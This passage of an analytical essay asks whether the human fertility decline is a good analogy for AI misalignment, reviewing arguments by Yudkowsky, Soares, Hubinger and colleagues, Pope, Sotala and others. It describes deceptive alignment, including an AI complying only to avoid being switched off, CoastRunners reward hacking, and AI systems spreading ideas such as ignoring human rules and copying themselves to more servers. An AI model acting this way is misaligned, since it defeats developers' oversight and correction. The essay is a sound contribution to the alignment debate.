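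The critics are also right that people leave fewer descendants than they could. Ordinary family sizes and the Uppsala records are the better evidence for this, since many couples could have a third child. The Dutch donor is weaker evidence because very few men could father a thousand children.

The claim that motives which once served fitness no longer do so still rests on historical evidence about status and other particular motives, because neither side's main evidence settles it. The size of the population reflects food and medicine as much as any wish for children. Men's lack of interest in sperm banks shows that their motives don't lead them to use a new opportunity to reproduce. But their ancestors never had that opportunity, so ignoring it cannot explain why people now have fewer children than their ancestors did.

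## What does the fertility decline show about aligning AI?

AI alignment means making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Developers train a system by adjusting it repeatedly until it scores well on some measure, somewhat as natural selection kept the genes whose carriers reproduced well. Selection for fitness produced people who use birth control and stop at two children. Some writers on AI therefore fear that training a system to be helpful could produce one that pursues a different goal, and that the difference will show only when its circumstances change.

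Low birth rates are the most vivid part of this comparison, but most versions of the argument barely depend on them. Those versions require only that people do not aim at fitness, which would be true even if every woman still had six children.

### From taste buds to training

The argument goes back to two essays that Yudkowsky wrote in 2007. *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* is about food. Taste buds that led people to scarce sugar and fat 50,000 years ago now lead them to ice cream. Yudkowsky mentions in passing that someone who overeats may get fewer dates and reproduce less, but does not discuss birth rates. *Thou Art Godshatter* does use contraception as an example, noting that human brains make sex enjoyable whether or not it could lead to a child. But the essay is mainly about how selection by a single criterion gave people many separate desires, for music and learning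 as well as for sex and children.

The same essay gives a reason to doubt the comparison with AI. Yudkowsky imagines a human engineer in evolution's place. Once brains could reason about consequences, the engineer would have told them what hunger and lust were for, and people would not have invented condoms. AI developers are human engineers, so perhaps they can avoid the same problem. But they do not write goals into a neural network line by line. They adjust the network until its behaviour scores well, and any goals it acquires are a by-product.

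*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) develops a theory of this difficulty. In its terms, a base optimizer (the training process) selects a network by how well it scores on a base objective. The resulting network may be a mesa-optimizer, meaning that it searches for ways to reach some goal of its own. That goal may differ from the base objective, a mismatch known as inner misalignment. Suppose developers train a program to reach the door of a maze, and every door in training is red. The program may have learned to seek doors or to seek red things, and developers cannot tell which from its scores. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, a program that seeks red things would skilfully go to the wrong place.

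In Hubinger and colleagues' analogy, natural selection is the base optimizer and human brains are mesa-optimizers. As evidence that the two have different goals, they note that people tend not to care how common their gene variants become. They mention a decision not to have children only as a "possible example" of what can follow from this difference. In a footnote, they add that they do not expect the analogy to survive close scrutiny. They offer it as an illustration and, to some extent, as proof that such a thing can happen, and leave the more careful arguments for later in the paper.

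Contraception became more prominent in this debate in 2022, when Yudkowsky made two points about evolution in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* that need different evidence. The first is about timing. People strayed from fitness long after they invented farming, when a great deal of new technology, including contraception, arrived very quickly and people also began to reflect more and learn more from culture. A rapid gain in an AI system's abilities might likewise upset many assumptions at once. The second point is that even intense training on an exact measure does not make that measure a goal of the trained mind. Yudkowsky's evidence is that people do not explicitly pursue fitness, so this point does not depend on birth rates.

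Births began to fall before good contraceptives were available, so the point about timing is only partly right. Yudkowsky's mention of culture fits the evidence better.

Soares's argument of the same year uses both kinds of evidence. His "sharp left turn" is a stage at which an AI system's abilities begin to work in many new areas but its good behaviour does not carry over. In his example, apes ate because they were hungry, without calculating how food affected their fitness. Their descendants became able to make that calculation but kept eating because they enjoyed food. They also invented condoms, which let them have sex without reproducing.

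The two writers then made their case in a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), its thesis is that people will lose control of superhuman AI by default. When the host of the podcast Clearer Thinking asked why today's mostly helpful chatbots should not give us hope, Soares answered with the book's analogy to human evolution.

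Good behaviour in familiar conditions can come from several different goals, and the fertility decline is relevant to aligning AI for this reason. An observer 10,000 years ago would have seen people raising as many children as the land could feed, but could not have told from their behaviour whether they wanted descendants or wanted sex, respect and the company of children. Low fertility adds evidence that this difference can matter a great deal once conditions change. The fact that people do not think about their genes would not show that on its own.

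### Loving children and valuing fitness

Soares later separated claims that people often conflate in these debates. The modest claim is that people do not maximize fitness and regularly give up some of it for other things. The more controversial claim is that if an AI valued goodness only in the way people value fitness, the future would not be particularly good.

To support the modest claim, Soares imagines an offer to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a mechanism that is better at everything the enjoyment evolved to do, such as leading you to safe places with plenty of food. If the change made you less attractive to partners, the offer would also make up for that. Someone who cared only about fitness would accept, but Soares expects most people to refuse.

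One objection is that people love their children, which seems close to valuing fitness. Soares replies by asking how parents would feel if their children could leave their biological bodies and live on as computer programs without genomes. Most parents would presumably still love them, even though the parents' genetic contribution would have ended. Parents love the child, who ordinarily happens to carry their genes. Adoption is a real example of parents loving a child who doesn't.

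Soares supports the claim about AI by arguing that two goals which agree in ordinary conditions usually diverge when someone pursues one to an extreme. A powerful AI could change the world far more than contraception has, so a small difference between its goals and ours could become a large one. Soares also considers the reply that an AI living among other intelligent beings would face pressure to become kind, fair and honest, as our ancestors did. Soares calls this wishful thinking but leaves the argument for another occasion.

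The fertility decline gives limited support to the claim about AI. Couples in rich countries love their children, often plan them carefully, and still stop at about two when they could probably raise four. An AI might be just as sincerely attached to people and still do much less for them than it could.

But unlike most of what people want from AI, fitness has no upper limit and depends on how many descendants other people leave. Someone who wants good health and a safe home can have enough of both. An AI that provided these things and then turned to other projects might leave people very well off, as long as its projects did not need the same land, energy and materials. Soares expects that they would need them. Careers and children compete for parents' time, but that is little evidence of whether an AI's aims would compete with human needs.

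### Could developers step in where evolution could not?

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that people ended up with goals other than fitness for reasons that do not apply to AI. Pope assumes that a brain adjusts itself twice a second, or about 1.2 billion times in a 20-year generation. In that time, selection makes one small change to the mix of genes. Genes build a brain with certain rewards, such as the pleasure of eating, and the brain then learns from those rewards for a lifetime. If a woman learns to prefer her career to a third child, evolution cannot intervene.

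AI developers can watch a system as it learns and change its data or its rewards. According to Pope, to repeat evolution's failure they would have to create a learner whose rewards don't refer to human values, give it about a billion times as much learning as their own process does, and leave it unsupervised. Pope compares evolution to a car company that fits landmines as hubcaps, where the only lesson for other carmakers is not to do the same.

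Pope also rejects the idea that modern people are a system trained in one environment and then used in another. A woman in Seoul learned what she wants in South Korea, not in the Pleistocene, so she and her distant ancestors are more like two separate training runs of the same program. This fits the evidence that people learn family norms from parents, neighbours and television. Pope therefore thinks learning within a lifetime is a more informative comparison for AI than evolution is, though he adds that this is a very low bar.

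The two comparisons match up like this:

| In AI training | If evolution is the training | If a lifetime is the training |
|---|---|---|
| The measure of success | Fitness | Built-in rewards, such as pleasure in food or approval |
| What training changes | The mix of genes | Connections in the brain |
| What comes out | A human being with certain rewards | An adult with certain habits and values |
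| What sets the measure | Nothing outside the process | Genes shaped by past selection |

Under the lifetime comparison, low fertility is still a failure, but it comes from the rewards that selection supplied. People learned from those rewards to raise many children in villages, and they learn from the same rewards to have few in cities. AI developers would make the equivalent mistake if they took a reward that worked well in one setting and reused it where it encourages the wrong thing. Hubinger and colleagues would call this a problem of outer alignment, because the fault is in the reward and not in a network that learned a different goal from it. Pope's argument is therefore strong against fertility decline as an example of inner misalignment, but developers still have the problem of choosing rewards that encourage the right thing in a new setting.

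Developers' ability to intervene is still a large advantage. Natural selection would need about a generation to raise fertility by 0.2 children, while developers can stop a training run and change it. But this helps only if they notice the problem and their correction works.

The comparison with evolution may make alignment look too easy in one respect. No human ancestor knew about natural selection, so none could behave well just to get past it. Hubinger and colleagues warn of "deceptive alignment", in which an AI system works out what its trainers reward and complies only to protect other goals. Nothing in the history of human fertility resembles this deception, and developers who saw only the system's good behaviour would have no reason to step in.

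### Was fitness ever the target?

Sotala (2023) argues in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* that evolution did not train people for fitness. Suppose a breeder who likes pale moths lets more of them breed. In Sotala's example, each copy of the gene variant for pale colour leaves 45 copies in the next generation, and each copy of the dark variant leaves 32.5. These numbers measure how strongly the breeder favours pale moths, but the breeder was selecting for colour, not fitness. Selection likewise favoured particular traits in people, such as care for children, and people still have those traits.

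A commenter on the post replies that a breeder's choice of colour determines which individuals reproduce, whereas in nature a colour spreads because it helps individuals survive and reproduce. Dark moths spread through sooty English cities because birds overlooked them, and pale ones returned when the air cleared. In both cases the favoured colour was the one that helped moths survive and reproduce, so "survival and reproduction" is a reasonable description of what selection favoured. The commenter is probably right, and the argument about AI does not need the word "target" in any case.

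Sotala also calls contraception a poor example, because people have always limited their families. Among the Ache, foragers in Paraguay, parents killed about a fifth of their children, and among the Ayoreo of Bolivia, 54 of 141 recorded births ended in infanticide. Sotala infers that people evolved to weigh children against other things and still do so in much the same way. These cases show that ancestors without modern contraceptives could decide against raising a child, but not that they normally stopped at one or two. At the Ache rate, a woman who bore six children would still have had nearly five to raise, on average.

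In the comments, Sotala distinguishes a weak and a strong form of the argument from evolution. Sotala accepts the weak form, that a motive keeps operating after its effects have changed, so developers cannot assume that a system trained to do something will keep doing it in new conditions. The strong form is that evolution gives good reason to expect an AI's behaviour to differ beyond recognition from what it was trained to do. Sotala rejects this because most people still want children and look after them.

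The evidence on fertility supports the weak form, but it also shows that recognizable motives are not necessarily reassuring. A farmer of 1800 would find South Korean parents quite familiar, because they love their children and work hard for them. Yet at current fertility rates, each generation is less than half the size of the last. Small changes in how people weigh familiar desires were enough to cause this decline.

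Sotala suggests, more hopefully, that an AI could be better aligned than people are, because developers can train it for one thing throughout, while selection gave people many competing desires. The commenter replies that an AI could want something different all along and make people happy during training only because they would otherwise switch it off. Training it for longer on making people happy would not reveal this as long as they could still switch it off.

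### Status as an abstract goal

Evolution gave people abstract desires as well as simple ones, such as a taste for sugar, that could be expected to lead them astray. The writer Eli Tyre gives the example of social status in *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status*. The signs of status differ greatly between cultures, but people recognize it nearly everywhere and plan for decades to get it. Some pursue it in scientific careers or on internet forums, which our distant ancestors could not have imagined. In the original post, Tyre took this as good news about alignment.

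After much criticism, Tyre called the post badly written and restated its point more narrowly. Evolution did not align people with fitness, but the example counts against the explanation that evolution can only give animals desires for things close to the senses. It does not show that alignment is easy. Tyre contrasts status with men's sexual tastes. A man who finds a woman attractive usually still does after learning that she is infertile, which suggests that he responds to visible signs of fertility rather than fertility itself. Tyre could find no similar list of sights and sounds that people want instead of status.

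Steven Byrnes, an AI-safety researcher who studies how the brain produces motives, doubts that people have status as a goal. A boy may want to sit with the popular children at lunch and dream of being a film star at dinner without having a concept that connects the two. Byrnes suggests that the brain finds it rewarding when other people, especially friends and idols, feel good about us. Learning then extends this reward to similar situations, including online ones without visible faces. An observer can describe the result as status-seeking, even though evolution did not have to build in a concept of status.

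On this account, the method would not work for fitness. A child can see many times a day whether people are pleased with it and learn from their reactions, but nobody can learn from their own inclusive fitness this way, because the total is complete only after death. Byrnes's explanation seems better than Tyre's because it is more detailed and requires less of evolution. For AI, it suggests that developers may find it much easier to train a system to seek approval, which they can give at once, than to seek people's long-term good.

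Another commenter argues that the pursuit of status shows that evolved motives can draw on a person's picture of the world and lead to years of planning, but that ordinary plans for marriage and children show this too. It does not show that people have one unified purpose, or that their purpose matches something anyone could define in advance. If "status" just means whatever people in different cultures turn out to compete for, then people pursue it by definition.

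Even if Tyre is right about his example, striving for status is also the best-supported mismatch explanation of low fertility. People may be having fewer children partly because this motive survived the move to modern life so well. A system can keep an abstract goal through enormous changes and still defeat the purpose the goal once served.

### Seven goals and two conclusions

In response to Tyre's post, dynomight made up scores for how strongly people still pursue seven evolved goals, and the scores averaged 8.2 out of ten. The list comes from psychologists who chose the goals for their connection with reproduction. Bodily needs such as food and warmth scored 9.5, avoiding violence and accidents scored 9, and finding a partner and keeping one scored 8 each.

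Dynomight concludes from the marks that evolution failed when it broke fitness down into smaller goals. Someone with excellent marks on all seven goals still has no reason to care about sperm donation. Similarly, an AI might do very well at every task its developers thought to train and still not pursue the purpose those tasks were meant to serve.

The opposite conclusion is that evolution did surprisingly well, since people with birth control still go to great trouble to have children. On this reading, motives that evolved among foragers have survived an enormous change in environment, and the motives of a carefully trained AI might too.

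The facts are the same in both cases, and the choice between them depends on the standard. The result is poor compared with the number of descendants people could have, but good compared with a species that loses interest in children altogether. Neither standard transfers directly to AI, where what matters is how much harm a given departure would do. An AI in charge of a power grid could do a great deal of harm with an average of 8.2.

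The exercise is also biased towards finding success. dynomight accepts that selection never aimed at these smaller goals, but argues that if people pursue one of them well, evolution could have done at least as well by aiming at it. If people pursue one badly, the goal may not have mattered for reproduction, so failures mostly do not count as evidence the way successes do. Choosing goals that mattered for reproduction in the past reduces this bias, since it rules out "successes" such as watching short videos, but does not remove it.

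### One case and many experiments

The fertility decline is only one case, however well we understand it. One case is enough to prove that selection can produce minds with aims other than reproductive success, and Hubinger and colleagues used it in roughly this way. But it helps little in estimating how often training will produce a similar mismatch in AI.

A simple calculation gives a rough idea of how much weight the fertility decline should carry. Suppose some unknown share of training processes produce minds with the wrong goals, and every share from 0% to 100% seemed equally likely at first. The best estimate of the share is then 1/2, and counting evolution as one bad case raises it to 2/3 by a standard rule of probability. But this treats evolution and AI training as the same kind of process, which Pope denies. If there is only a 30% chance that they are alike in the relevant way, the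 estimate becomes 0.3 × 2/3 + 0.7 × 1/2, or 55%. The starting assumptions are arbitrary, but with any similar ones a single doubtful comparison should change the estimate only slightly.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that Yudkowsky and Soares's book has less evidence than its title suggests. The three run an AI company, so they have an interest in the debate, but their request for evidence is reasonable. Researchers can now train AI systems, put them in new situations and repeat the experiment, which nobody can do with human evolution.

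Some of the clearest evidence concerns reward hacking, in which a system gets a good score without doing what the score is meant to measure. In a well-known early example from 2016, OpenAI trained a program to play the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*, which gives points for hitting targets along the course. The program learned to circle in a lagoon, where it kept hitting the same targets and never finished the race.

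Reward hacking is in one way the reverse of what people did. Fitness is the score in evolution, and people mostly ignore it in favour of things that used to go with it. The boat program scored very well but failed at what the score was meant to encourage. Reward hacking supports the general worry that training can produce unwanted behaviour, but it doesn't confirm the specific pattern that the fertility decline suggests. Researchers could look for that pattern by training a system on a task where two goals earn the same score, then testing it where the goals require different actions, as in the maze with red doors.

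The history of fertility may be a better guide to how behaviour spreads among AI systems. dynomight worries that culture helped evolution, since many parents raise their children to want families of their own, but that culture among machines would work against their developers. If AI systems exchange ideas, the ones that spread best may be those that encourage copying, such as advice to ignore human rules and move to more servers.

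Small-family norms suggest a somewhat different danger. They spread by persuasion even though the people who adopted them had fewer children. Ideas might spread among AI systems in the same way, and the most persuasive ones need not be the ones developers want. Developers who tested each system alone could miss this, because it would appear only once the systems communicated.
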